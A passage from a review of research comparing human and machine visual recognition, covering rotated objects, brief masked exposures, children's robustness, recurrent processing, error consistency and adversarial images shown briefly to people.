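| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
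| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

On rotated objects, five of the seven vision-language models did better than people who had 40 ms to look. Only the two Gemini models did better than people who had 150 ms, and no model did better than people who had unlimited time. Whether GPT-4o has human-level robustness to unusual poses therefore depends on how long the people in the comparison could look.

Chance is 50% in a two-way choice, so the raw scores understate how much worse people do when they have less time. After a correction for guessing, people recognized about 98% of the rotated objects with unlimited time, 77% at 150 ms and 40% at 40 ms.

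The comparison between 40 and 150 ms is the cleanest, because only the exposure and the group of people changed. Removing the time limit also removed the mask, allowed eye movements and put the two names on the screen with the picture. People had also seen each picture once before. Ollikka and colleagues consider the effect of this negligible because the task was so easy without a time limit. That is reasonable, but the names may have mattered more. Someone who knows that the object is either a stretcher or a matchstick can look for the parts that distinguish the two.

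The networks made errors because the objects were rotated, not because the pictures looked artificial. When the researchers turned the objects only 10 degrees from upright, the five networks classified 91.1% to 100% of them correctly. SWAG, the most accurate of the five on rotated objects, was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs, but its accuracy still fell from 100% on upright objects to 70.1% on rotated ones.

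The chat models date from 2023 and 2024, so the low scores among them are out of date. Gemini 1.5 Flash already scored within about one picture of the people with unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues do not know why it did so well. It may have been trained on more pictures of rotated objects, or on these very objects, which were available online. It was also able to use the two names while interpreting the picture, but so were the other chat models.

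Some of the differences between chat models may have little to do with vision. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it was neither of the two names, which might help explain why Claude 3 Opus scored below chance. Rewording the question also changed scores on the rotated pictures chosen to be difficult, lowering Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% and raising GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

### How the choice of pictures affects the gap

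Ollikka and colleagues chose the rotated pictures using EfficientNet, the same Noisy Student network that led the ranking by Geirhos and colleagues. For each object, they picked one rotation that EfficientNet labelled correctly and one that it got wrong. It labelled every rotation of six objects correctly, so it got only 45 of the 96 pictures wrong. The incorrect name in each two-way choice was either EfficientNet's wrong answer or, where it was right, one of its next-best guesses.

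The researchers left EfficientNet out of the comparison, but networks tend to make the same mistakes, so a test built on one network's failures could still make all networks look worse. The experiment with cropped pictures in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* had the same problem.

Ollikka and colleagues scored the pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly separately from those it had got wrong. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the first group and 54.2% on the second, while people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. On the first group, people with unlimited time were right almost every time, and SWAG was right 82% of the time. This is good evidence that people have an advantage, because choosing pictures that one network gets right should favour other networks.

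The selection still affects the size of the gap. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses, but its failures make up 47% of the rotated pictures in the test. If we weight the two groups by how often they occur among random poses, the five networks would average

0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% = 76.3%,

compared with 67.1% in the test. People's scores would change little, so people with 40 ms would probably fall behind the networks, while people with 150 ms would still lead by about 12 points. The finding that 40 ms brings people down to the networks' level is therefore partly a product of how many difficult pictures the test contains.

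### Which objects people and networks get wrong

People who viewed images for 40 ms scored similarly to the vision networks, but the two groups often failed on different objects. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which is how much more often two observers err on the same images than chance predicts. The five networks agreed with one another significantly more than they agreed with people.

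The networks labelled one picture of a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because the stretcher's thin legs look like matches. People mostly answered correctly, since the whole object looks nothing like a matchstick. The networks correctly labelled a picture of a jellyfish, but people who saw it for 40 ms often chose "lampshade", which fits its overall shape and colour. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people who see an object briefly rely on its structure, while networks rely on details such as the pattern on the jellyfish.

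This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it by looking at examples after the experiment. They acknowledge that a proper test would change an object's texture and structure separately.

Guessing is also a possible, and simpler, cause of the low agreement between people and networks. People scored 69.8% in a two-way choice, which suggests that they guessed on about 60% of the rotated pictures. Wrong guesses match the errors of others only by chance. EfficientNet had misclassified nearly half of the pictures, which makes it more likely that other networks would fail on the same ones. The result shows that the networks are more like each other than like people, but it leaves open how much of that difference comes from a different way of seeing.

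### Children and the need for experience

Most of the networks that did best in the benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues had trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains. People might also owe their robustness to years of looking at things, in which case young children should be much less robust than adults.

Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 300 ms, followed by a noise mask, and the children pointed to one of 16 icons. Black and white specks covered up to 35% of the pixels in some pictures, and a distortion jumbled small parts of others.

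On the distorted pictures, even the 4- to 6-year-olds did better than networks trained only on ImageNet. The children made more mistakes than adults on both clean and distorted pictures, but distortion reduced both groups' accuracy by about the same proportion. Part of the gap between the groups came from particular objects such as clocks. The children recognized 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults.

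Other work finds slower development. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites evidence that recognition in clutter, noise or unusual orientations does not become adult-like until at least age ten. Both findings can be right, because children's overall accuracy can keep rising while the share of it lost to distortion stays the same.

Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images a child has seen. Their lowest estimate assumes one new image per waking minute. Their highest, about 150 times larger, counts every fixation, which comes to 2.56 images a second for the youngest group. Even by the highest estimate, 13- to 15-year-olds have seen only 779 million images, while SWAG, which was about as robust as they were, processed 7.2 billion during training.

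How many fewer images a child needs than a network depends on how one counts them. Twelve hours awake a day adds up to about 95 million seconds by age six. At one new image every eight seconds, that makes 12 million images. BiT-M, a network about as robust as a child of six or seven, learned from a collection of 14 million, only slightly more than the child's total. However, BiT-M went through its collection many times, so it processed far more images in total than a child does.

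Huber and colleagues also used only photographs that at least two adults had recognized in earlier experiments. They did this to avoid discouraging the children, but it favours people over networks because it excludes some photographs that networks recognize and people miss.

Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition in young children*, tested even younger children with less visual information. They showed 128 children aged 3 to 5 outlines of objects that were complete, had distorted lines or had parts of the lines missing. Each outline appeared for 100 to 300 ms, with a mask both before and after it, and the children chose between two answers. The 4- and 5-year-olds did better than chance with every kind of outline at every exposure. The 3-year-olds also did so with complete outlines, but they beat chance only at 200 ms with distorted lines and only at 250 ms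 with missing lines.

There is no obvious reason why a 3-year-old would recognize a distorted outline at 200 ms but not at 250 ms. Only about 42 children across three age groups saw each kind of outline, so the 3-year-olds' results at single exposures are rough. The researchers also adjusted the exposure time during the experiment. If children who did well moved on to shorter exposures, the scores at 100 ms would come mostly from the more able children.

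Ayzenberg and Lourenco compared the children with several networks, using the best of six methods for turning each network's output into an answer. The networks mostly matched only the youngest children, at the shortest exposures or on the hardest outlines. Among networks designed to resemble the brain, recurrent networks generally did better than feedforward ones, and networks trained on more varied pictures did better than those trained on ordinary photographs.

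The journal version of this work appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2025. According to Temple University (2025), some models outperformed the children, but only those with more visual experience than a person could ever have. The two studies of children are therefore good evidence that robustness to these changes does not require billions of images, but they do not show how children achieve it. Evolution may have prepared the visual system for the task, and a child who walks around a chair or picks up a cup learns from a continuous series of views, which web photographs do not provide.

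A fixed exposure time may not test children and adults equally. *Slow vision as a developmental feature* reports brain recordings from experiments with 160 infants, in which 4-month-olds categorized objects seven times more slowly than adults and 9-month-olds three times more slowly. If some of that slowness remains at age three, 100 ms is a harder test for a preschooler than for an adult, and the results understate what preschoolers can recognize.

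### What a brief exposure makes equal

Other comparisons have used even shorter exposures. In *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2016), where the best networks matched people, each picture appeared for 25 ms. In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, people saw each picture for 32 ms. The table shows how much the conditions for people have varied.

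| Comparison | Exposure | Mask after the picture | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* | 25 ms | Yes, after a 25 ms blank | 5 |
| *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* | 32 ms | Yes | 27 |
| Ollikka and colleagues | 40 ms, 150 ms, unlimited | Yes, except with unlimited time | 2 |
| Dodge and Karam | 100 ms | No | 8 |
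| Ayzenberg and Lourenco | 100–300 ms | Yes | 2 |
| Geirhos and colleagues | 200 ms | Yes | 16 |
| Huber and colleagues | 300 ms | Yes | 16 |

Researchers use brief exposures to give people and networks either the same input or the same amount of computation. An exposure of 200 ms equalizes the input fairly well, because it limits a person to a single fixation, much as a network gets a single image. At 300 ms, a person might have time to begin an eye movement.

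Equal computation is much harder to arrange. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that visual information travels mainly in the feedforward direction for about the first 80 ms, after which recurrent processing begins within the visual system. A 200 ms exposure would leave more than 100 ms for recurrent processing before the mask appears. The human scores in the benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues are therefore better described as accuracy at a single glance than as feedforward performance.

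Exposures of 25 to 40 ms come closer to isolating the first pass. VanRullen (2008) points out in *The power of the feed-forward sweep* that a mask shown about 30 ms after a picture appears has essentially no effect on people's earliest correct responses. These responses seem to depend on signals that stay ahead of the mask all the way through the visual system. But a shorter exposure also reduces the information people receive, while a network gets every pixel however little computation it does. When people score lower at 40 ms, researchers cannot easily tell how much of the loss comes from less input and how much from less processing.

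The main objection to brief exposures is that they remove the ability a robustness test is meant to measure. In the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, cutting the time to 150 ms did not lower people's scores on upright objects but lowered them by about 10 points on rotated ones. *Beyond core object recognition* (2019) found a similar effect with partly hidden objects. A backward mask made recognition significantly worse only for partly hidden objects, and it also weakened the information about them in brain recordings between 185 and 237 ms. For fully visible objects, the recordings with and without a mask did not differ significantly.

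Masks can make even ordinary photographs harder to recognize if they come early enough. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) used 24 pictures of everyday objects in real surroundings. People were right about 79% of the time when a mask came 17 ms after the picture and 88% when it came after 600 ms, where chance was 50%. So a very short exposure lowers people's scores even on everyday pictures, while an exposure of 100 to 200 ms mostly lowers their scores on difficult ones.

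Ollikka and colleagues suggest several reasons why people need the extra time. The brain may have to collect more information, since fine and coarse details reach it at different times. It may also need recurrent processing, or eye movements that bring different parts of the object into view. They think exchanges between the visual system and other brain areas take at least 150 ms to begin, so they could not explain the improvement from 40 to 150 ms. Recurrence within the visual system could explain it, but so could the additional visual input.

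They also criticize Geirhos and colleagues for comparing networks only with people who had limited time. But the time limit does not fully explain why the two studies reached such different conclusions, because people given 150 ms, less than in the benchmark, still beat the five vision networks by 21 points on rotated objects. The kind of change must matter too. Most of the benchmark's distortions affect local details, while turning an object in depth changes the whole image.

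More time might also help people less with some distortions than with unusual poses. A rotated corkscrew still shows most of its parts, and a person can work out how they fit together. Heavy noise destroys information that looking longer cannot restore. Researchers could test this by showing the benchmark's images to a new group of people without a time limit. If people overtook the best models on most of the twelve sets where models lead, the benchmark's main conclusion would apply only to people who get a single glance.

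The fair viewing time depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer. A researcher who wants to know whether a feedforward network resembles the first stage of human vision should use short, masked exposures. A company that wants to replace people who check photographs for damaged goods should give them the several seconds they have at work. Reporting only people's 200 ms score would make the model look better than the staff it replaces.

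The case for brief exposures is weaker with chat models. Geirhos and colleagues limited people to 200 ms because most of the models they tested did a fixed amount of computation. A model that writes several paragraphs of reasoning before naming an object does far more than one pass through a network, so there is no reason to limit people to a glance when comparing them with it.

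## Whether people given a glimpse make a network's mistakes

Many comparisons at brief exposures assume that a masked glimpse leaves a person with only the first feedforward sweep through the visual system, and that a feedforward network is a good model of this sweep. If both are true, people given a glimpse should fail on the same pictures as the network. Pictures that people recognize only with more time would need recurrent processing, and a network that fails on them would fail because it has none.

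There is good evidence that the brain does extra work on some pictures that networks find hard. The rest of the argument is weaker. In the most direct test so far, showing people pictures for less time did not make their mistakes more like a network's.

### What a mask interrupts

The usual evidence that masks stop recurrent processing is that they harm recognition of some pictures much more than others. Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, showed 21 people objects from five categories, such as chairs and fruits, for 25 to 150 ms. Some objects were whole, and others had only a few randomly chosen parts showing. Without a mask, people were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible and 59% when about 10% was. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A noise mask affected recognition of whole objects only at the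 shortest exposures, but it severely reduced accuracy on partly visible objects at exposures of up to 100 ms.

Tang and colleagues also used recordings from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients who had seen similar pictures. Signals that distinguished categories typically came about 50 ms later for partly visible objects than for whole ones. The mask also tended to impair recognition more for pictures with longer delays, though the correlation was only 0.37 and came from two electrodes.

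These results fit the idea that recognizing partly visible objects requires feedback, which the mask cuts off. But they could also reflect the loss of input, since a few fragments of a chair provide less visual information than a whole chair.

A mask also probably does not stop all feedback. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* cites evidence that signals can return from one visual area to the one below it within about 10 ms. If a mask appears 50 ms after a picture, its signals reach each area roughly 50 ms after the picture's do, so neighbouring areas could exchange signals about the picture before the mask interferes.

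Short exposures may even increase recurrent processing. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* measured brain activity while people watched very fast sequences of pictures. With shorter viewing times, the first response peaked earlier, which suggests that the next picture had cut it short, but information about the picture's category peaked later in the high-level visual areas. The researchers concluded that the brain makes up for the shortened input with extra recurrent processing. If they are right, people rely more on feedback when the glimpse is shorter, which is the opposite of what the argument assumes.

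### Images that monkeys solve later

In experiments published in 2019, researchers at MIT looked for recurrent processing by recording from monkeys' brains. They first collected 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears and chairs. Two monkeys saw each picture for 100 ms and then chose between two objects. The researchers gave the same task to AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network from 2012. They picked out 266 "challenge" images, which the monkeys recognized much better than AlexNet did, and 149 "control" images, on which the monkeys and AlexNet did about equally well. People took 25 ms longer to respond to the challenge images than to the control images.

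The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognizes objects. For each 10 ms of activity, they trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the recordings. They counted an image as solved once this classifier was as accurate as the monkeys' choices. The median solution time, measured from when the image appeared, was 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images.

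The cells began responding to both kinds of image at almost exactly the same time, so the 30 ms delay did not come from a slower start. The delay was still about 24 ms after the researchers equalized basic properties of the images, such as brightness and contrast. It was about 28 ms when the monkeys looked at the images without having to choose.

In a masking test, the monkeys did worse on challenge images than on control images when a mask followed the picture after 34 to 100 ms, but equally well on both when the exposure lasted 267 ms.

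This is strong evidence that the brain needs extra processing time for pictures that AlexNet gets wrong. The researchers considered recurrence the simplest explanation, but their recordings could not show whether the feedback stays within IT cortex, involves earlier visual areas or comes from elsewhere in the brain. Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates* describes a later monkey study that points to circuits in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

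### Is a feedforward network a model of the first sweep?

According to *Beyond core object recognition*, several kinds of study support the view that a single sweep is largely enough to recognize objects despite changes in position, size and rotation. Networks became a candidate model of that sweep when they began to match recordings from the brain. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) showed two monkeys 1,960 pictures for 100 ms each and recorded from their IT cortex. The best networks' internal activity was about as useful as the monkeys' brain activity for sorting the objects into categories. Cadieu and colleagues noted that the networks might still work differently from the brain.

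They averaged the brain activity from 70 to 170 ms after each picture appeared. That window includes the 145 ms at which the MIT team's monkeys typically solved the challenge images, so the match included activity after the first sweep. The MIT team separated early activity from late and found that AlexNet predicted 44% of the explainable variation in the cells' responses at around 100 ms, but less than 20% after 150 ms. This supports the claim that a network like AlexNet resembles the early response, though even there it missed more than half of the explainable variation.

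The claim is harder to defend for deeper networks, because they can perform some of the same computations as recurrent ones. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) explains that one can "unroll" any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps by making a copy of its layers for each step. A three-layer network that runs for three steps becomes a nine-layer feedforward network that gives the same answers.

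The monkey recordings suggest that something like this happens. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late IT responses about 6 percentage points better than eight-layer networks did, and a small recurrent network also predicted them better than the eight-layer networks. The deeper networks had fewer challenge images, and the monkeys took even longer to solve the ones that remained.

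A recurrent network uses the same connections at every step, while its unrolled version needs a new set for each step. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that some unrolled networks would be too large for a brain or a practical device. But "feedforward" only describes how a network's parts are connected, and a deep enough feedforward network may be closer to a person who has had time to process the picture than to one who has only glimpsed it.

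### Measuring shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, the measure of shared mistakes that Ollikka and colleagues later used for unusual poses. To calculate it, a researcher records only whether each observer got each picture right or wrong, then works out a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

Here *a* is the share of pictures on which the two observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. The agreement expected by chance, *e*, depends on their accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂:

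*e* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 pictures and a network on 70. By chance, they would both be right on 56 pictures and both wrong on 6, so *e* is 62%. The table shows a possible result, with the numbers expected by chance in brackets.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 61 (56) | 19 (24) |
| Person wrong | 9 (14) | 11 (6) |

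The observed agreement is 72%, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.26. A kappa of 0 means the observers agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa as the share of answers that one of two equally accurate observers would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce their level of agreement. If a network copied 40% of a person's answers in this way, the expected kappa would be 0.4.

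Kappa becomes unstable when observers make few mistakes. Suppose two observers are both right on 96 pictures and both wrong on one, and each also misses one picture that the other gets right. Their kappa is 0.49, but one more picture that both get wrong would raise it to 0.66. If they were both right on 49 pictures and both wrong on 49, with the same two disagreements, the extra picture would raise kappa only from 0.96 to 0.9604. When exactly one observer is perfect, kappa is always 0, however accurate the other is.

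Klein and colleagues estimate that even with 400 pictures, a 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap earlier work had reported between people and networks. They reanalysed the model-vs-human benchmark and concluded that the gap is probably real, but that many of the differences between networks could be due to chance.

In the 2020 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, which showed images for 200 ms, people agreed with one another well above chance, and networks agreed with one another even more. Agreement between people and networks was close to chance for line drawings and for pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. CORnet-S, a recurrent network designed to resemble the visual system, made much the same mistakes as the feedforward ResNet-50.

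### The test at six exposures

These results left open whether people start out like networks and diverge later. Feedback, memory or expectations could change a person's answer during the 200 ms exposure or after it. If so, people's mistakes should be most like a network's at some shorter exposure, long enough to see the picture but too short for much further processing.

The experiment in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* tested this by hurrying people as much as possible. They sat in a dark cabin at a touchscreen and saw each picture for one of six durations from 8.3 to 267 ms. A high-contrast noise mask then covered the picture for 200 ms. Next, eight symbols appeared, and people had to tap the one for the right category: airplane, bear, bike, bird, boat, car, dog or elephant. They had to answer within 800 ms of the picture's disappearance.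 The researchers repeated the two longest exposures with a limit of 1.5 seconds to reduce random errors. The median response came 694 ms after the picture appeared, 169 ms faster than in the earlier experiments, in which people used a mouse. Each person completed 5,760 trials over two days.

The researchers first removed pictures with wrong labels or more than one plausible answer. On the rest, the networks were right at least 98.2% of the time, which left too few mistakes for a stable kappa. The researchers therefore also used pictures with added noise or blur, choosing the weakest levels that brought the average accuracy of the most modern networks below 90%.

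The researchers tested ten networks. Four were older ones trained only on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Five, including two CLIP models, a vision transformer and Noisy Student, had more modern training. The tenth was BagNet, which cannot use the overall layout of a picture. They included it as a check, since it should not resemble people.

At 267 ms, people were right on 91% of noisy pictures and 87% of blurred ones, compared with 95% of clean ones.

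The consistency between people and networks was about zero at an exposure of 8.3 ms, when people were guessing, and rose with longer exposures. It never exceeded about 0.4, the level known from earlier work with longer exposures. All ten networks were less consistent with people than people were with one another. Using only the faster half of people's responses, which were 80 ms faster on average, did not meaningfully change the results.

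Apart from the networks that coped badly with noise and blur, no design or training method stood out as more human-like. BagNet was the least human-like on blurred pictures, as expected. The overall result fits the low agreement between people and networks on unusual poses.

### Other explanations for the low consistency

Differences in accuracy could account for part of the result. If a person is right much less often than a network, the two cannot agree on every picture, so kappa cannot reach 1. The highest possible kappa is

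(1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂| − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

The table gives this limit for an accurate network and for a less accurate one.

| Person's accuracy | Highest kappa with a network at 85% | Highest kappa with a network at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.20 |

The modern networks averaged 87% accuracy on noisy pictures and 83% on blurred ones. A person who is right 40% of the time, as at 17 ms, could not have a kappa much above 0.2 with such a network, even if the person's first sweep worked exactly as the network does, so an early peak would have been almost impossible to see. This limit also affects the comparison with pairs of people, who tend to be about equally accurate and can therefore reach a higher kappa.

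The less accurate networks provide a fairer test at short exposures. When the researchers plotted the results for blurred pictures separately for each network, they again reported no higher consistency at short exposures, so accuracy probably does not explain everything. A better experiment would adjust the noise or blur for each network so that its accuracy matched people's at each exposure.

People may also still have had time for feedback. To estimate how much, the researchers had people tap a highlighted symbol as fast as they could, which took a median of 367 ms. Subtracting this from 694 ms leaves about 300 ms. Signals take about 100 ms to reach IT cortex, so at most about 200 ms remained for recurrent processing. The monkeys' brains had needed only about 30 ms more for challenge images than for control images, so 200 ms is plenty of time for feedback to affect the answer. The researchers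 say they could not rule this out, and suggest measuring brain signals or rapid eye movements instead.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that hurrying people does not make them make the same kinds of mistakes as networks. It gives weaker evidence that the first sweep differs from a network, because the experiment may not have isolated that sweep.

Results on noisy or blurred pictures may not hold for ordinary photographs, because kappa can vary greatly between sets of pictures. For ResNet-50 and one of the CLIP models, it was 0.67 on clean photographs that ResNet-50 had not trained on and 0.0 on clean photographs from its training set. With noise or blur, the source of the photographs hardly mattered. The photographs with known minimum viewing times would allow a test without artificial distortion, since many networks make plenty of mistakes on the ones that need longer viewing.

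The ten networks are also old, all from a benchmark published in 2021. Evidence up to 2025 suggests that newer networks have not become more human-like. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images for models trained on huge collections of web pictures, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models. That is no clear improvement, although the two experiments used different pictures.

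### Do failures on slow images reveal missing recurrence?

Adding recurrent connections to a network can test whether it fails for lack of them. Tang and colleagues added them to one of AlexNet's upper layers, which made the network's activity for a partly visible object more like its activity for whole objects. Accuracy on partly visible objects rose significantly, to 57%. When they fed the network a mask after only two steps, its accuracy fell to 37%, much as a mask lowers people's accuracy. The network's pattern of successes across objects also became more like people's as it ran for more steps.

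This shows that recurrence can solve the problem, but other changes might too. Tang and colleagues trained the networks to classify only whole objects, so that any success with partly visible ones would come from generalizing. They noted that a feedforward network could also, in principle, recognize partly visible objects.

A larger comparison found no special benefit from recurrence. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) showed pictures to 218 people for 50 ms, with or without a mask. They made the objects harder to recognize in 16 ways, such as covering them with blobs, deleting parts or adding clutter. As in Tang and colleagues' experiment, the mask significantly lowered accuracy only in the harder conditions, where people also responded more slowly.

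Maniquet and colleagues then ran fifteen networks on the task, some feedforward and some with various recurrent connections. Larger networks were more accurate, and once the researchers had accounted for size, recurrence made no significant difference. The most accurate network, VGG16, is feedforward.

They also compared which categories people and networks confused with each other, such as how often each mistook a cat for a bird. This is a coarser measure than error consistency because it does not track individual pictures. If a mask leaves people with only a feedforward sweep, feedforward networks should match people better with a mask than without one. The table shows the correlations between the networks' confusions and people's.

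| Networks | People with a mask | People without a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Recurrent | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Contrary to the prediction, feedforward networks matched people slightly better without the mask. Removing the mask improved the recurrent networks' match more, which fits the argument, but Maniquet and colleagues report no test of that difference. Their data on people's confusions were only moderately reliable. The recurrent networks were fairly small and ran for just five steps, so another kind of recurrence might still make networks more human-like. Some recurrent models predict people's reaction times better than feedforward models of the same size.

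None of these experiments selected pictures by minimum viewing time, and the challenge images in the monkey study did not require long viewing. The monkeys recognized them after viewing them for 100 ms, and their brains needed only about 30 ms longer than for the control images. Recognizing photographs in the 10-second group may require eye movements or time to consider several possibilities, and fast feedback within the visual system might not be enough.

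The largest CLIP model was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on slow ObjectNet photographs. Both are feedforward, so recurrence cannot explain the difference. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that networks fail on slow images because they lack recurrence. To show that missing recurrence causes these failures, researchers would need to train two networks of the same size on the same data, one with recurrence and one without, and find that the recurrent network's advantage was larger on slow photographs than on quick ones.

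## Adversarial images shown briefly to people

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, while people see little change. In a well-known example, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small to see. If people resist such changes only because they have time for feedback in the brain or a second look, a brief, masked exposure should remove much of that resistance.

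To make an adversarial image, a program starts with a photograph *x*, picks a wrong class *t*, and searches for the altered picture *x*′ that solves

maximize P(*t* | *x*′), subject to |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*.

Here P(*t* | *x*′) is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class, and each *x*ᵢ is the red, green or blue value of one pixel, from 0 to 255. The limit ε is the most any value can change. The change is hard to see at ε = 2 and plainly visible at ε = 32, which is an eighth of the full range. Mayo and colleagues used the smallest change that causes a misclassification as one of their predictors of viewing time.

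Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that an adversarial image is meant to cause a mistake, not a disagreement with people. If it were defined by disagreement with people, no adversarial image could fool a person. They count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the original photograph, which only makes sense if the change to the photograph is too small to turn the object into something else.

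Experiments on people can support three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The weakest is that an adversarial change biases people, so they pick the class it was aimed at slightly more often than chance. A stronger claim is that people misname the object, for instance by calling an altered cat a dog when "cat" is also an option. The strongest is that people are as fragile as networks, meaning that changes of the same size cause errors about as often in both.

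### Altered pictures shown for 63 ms

A program can alter a picture to fool a network because it can calculate how each pixel affects the network's answer. Nobody can do this for a person's brain. Elsayed and colleagues relied instead on transfer, the tendency of a picture that fools several networks to fool others too. They designed each change to fool ten networks at once. They also put a filter in front of each network that blurred the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the changes could not depend on detail that people cannot see.

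Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 ms (71 ms in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 ms each. They then had a little over two seconds to choose between two names, which were cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. Some pictures were unaltered, and some had a change of ε = 32 meant to push the answer toward the other name. A third set had the same kind of change turned upside down. That change is just as strong but no longer lines up with the object, so it shows how much harm comes from clutter alone.

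People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on these controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate on the adversarial pictures.

The correct name was always available on these trials, so the result supports the claim that people misname objects, but only on a small share of trials. It does not support the claim that people are as fragile as networks. In a talk on the experiment, Elsayed and colleagues reported that two networks not used to make the pictures correctly classified 85% to 95% of the controls but only 6% to 17% of the adversarial pictures, a drop of 72 to 89 percentage points.

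On other trials, neither name was correct. In a session on cats and dogs, for example, people might see an airplane with a change aimed at "dog", this time with ε = 40. They chose the targeted name significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. Clutter cannot explain this, because it would not favour one wrong name over the other. Since people could not answer correctly, these trials can support only the claim of bias. The bias was significant in people's faster answers but not in their slower ones. This does not show that longer viewing removes the bias, because people saw the images equally briefly in both cases. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered faster when a change had made them more confident.

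### Smaller changes and unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues wanted to test changes as small as those that fool networks, with no time limit. When people can look for as long as they like, they nearly always answer according to the real object. The researchers therefore showed two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions contained the same object, so the object could not determine the choice. The pictures stayed on the screen until the person answered. The changes had an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and each of the three experiments had about 390 people.

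The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how often people chose the version that the networks favoured. Chance is 50%.

| The two versions | Share choosing the version the networks favoured |
|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 53–55% |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that change mirrored | 55–57% |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 55–57% |

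The comparison between "cat" and "truck" is the most convincing. In some blocks of trials, people chose which version looked more like a cat, and in others, which looked more like a truck. Their choices shifted with the question, although the pictures were the same. If they had been picking the less distorted picture, the question would have made no difference.

The bias grew with ε but was already measurable at ε = 2, where people in this third experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the pictures made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. If all other choices were random, with even odds, the change to the pictures determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

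These experiments support only the claim of bias. People made relatively few errors when naming single altered pictures, even at ε = 16.

Guesswork may also explain part of the bias. Veerabadran and colleagues told people to use their own judgment, but also that a machine would do the same task and that the researchers would compare the answers. Some people may have tried to predict the machine's answers. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people are good at this, even with pictures that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed such agreement between people and machines largely to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and to the short list of possible answers. Agreement fell almost to chance when these factors were controlled.

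Guesswork is less likely to explain people's responses to the smallest changes, because they would have had little to base a guess on. Veerabadran and colleagues also found no sign that people responded more to changes that were easier to see.

### Changes found with robustly trained networks

In adversarial training, developers make a network harder to fool by altering its training pictures to fool it and then teaching it the correct labels. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to design image changes meant to affect human perception. They expected these networks to work better than ordinary ones because earlier studies had found that they more closely resemble the primate visual system.

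They limited the total change to a picture, not the change to each value:

‖δ‖ = √(Σ δᵢ²),

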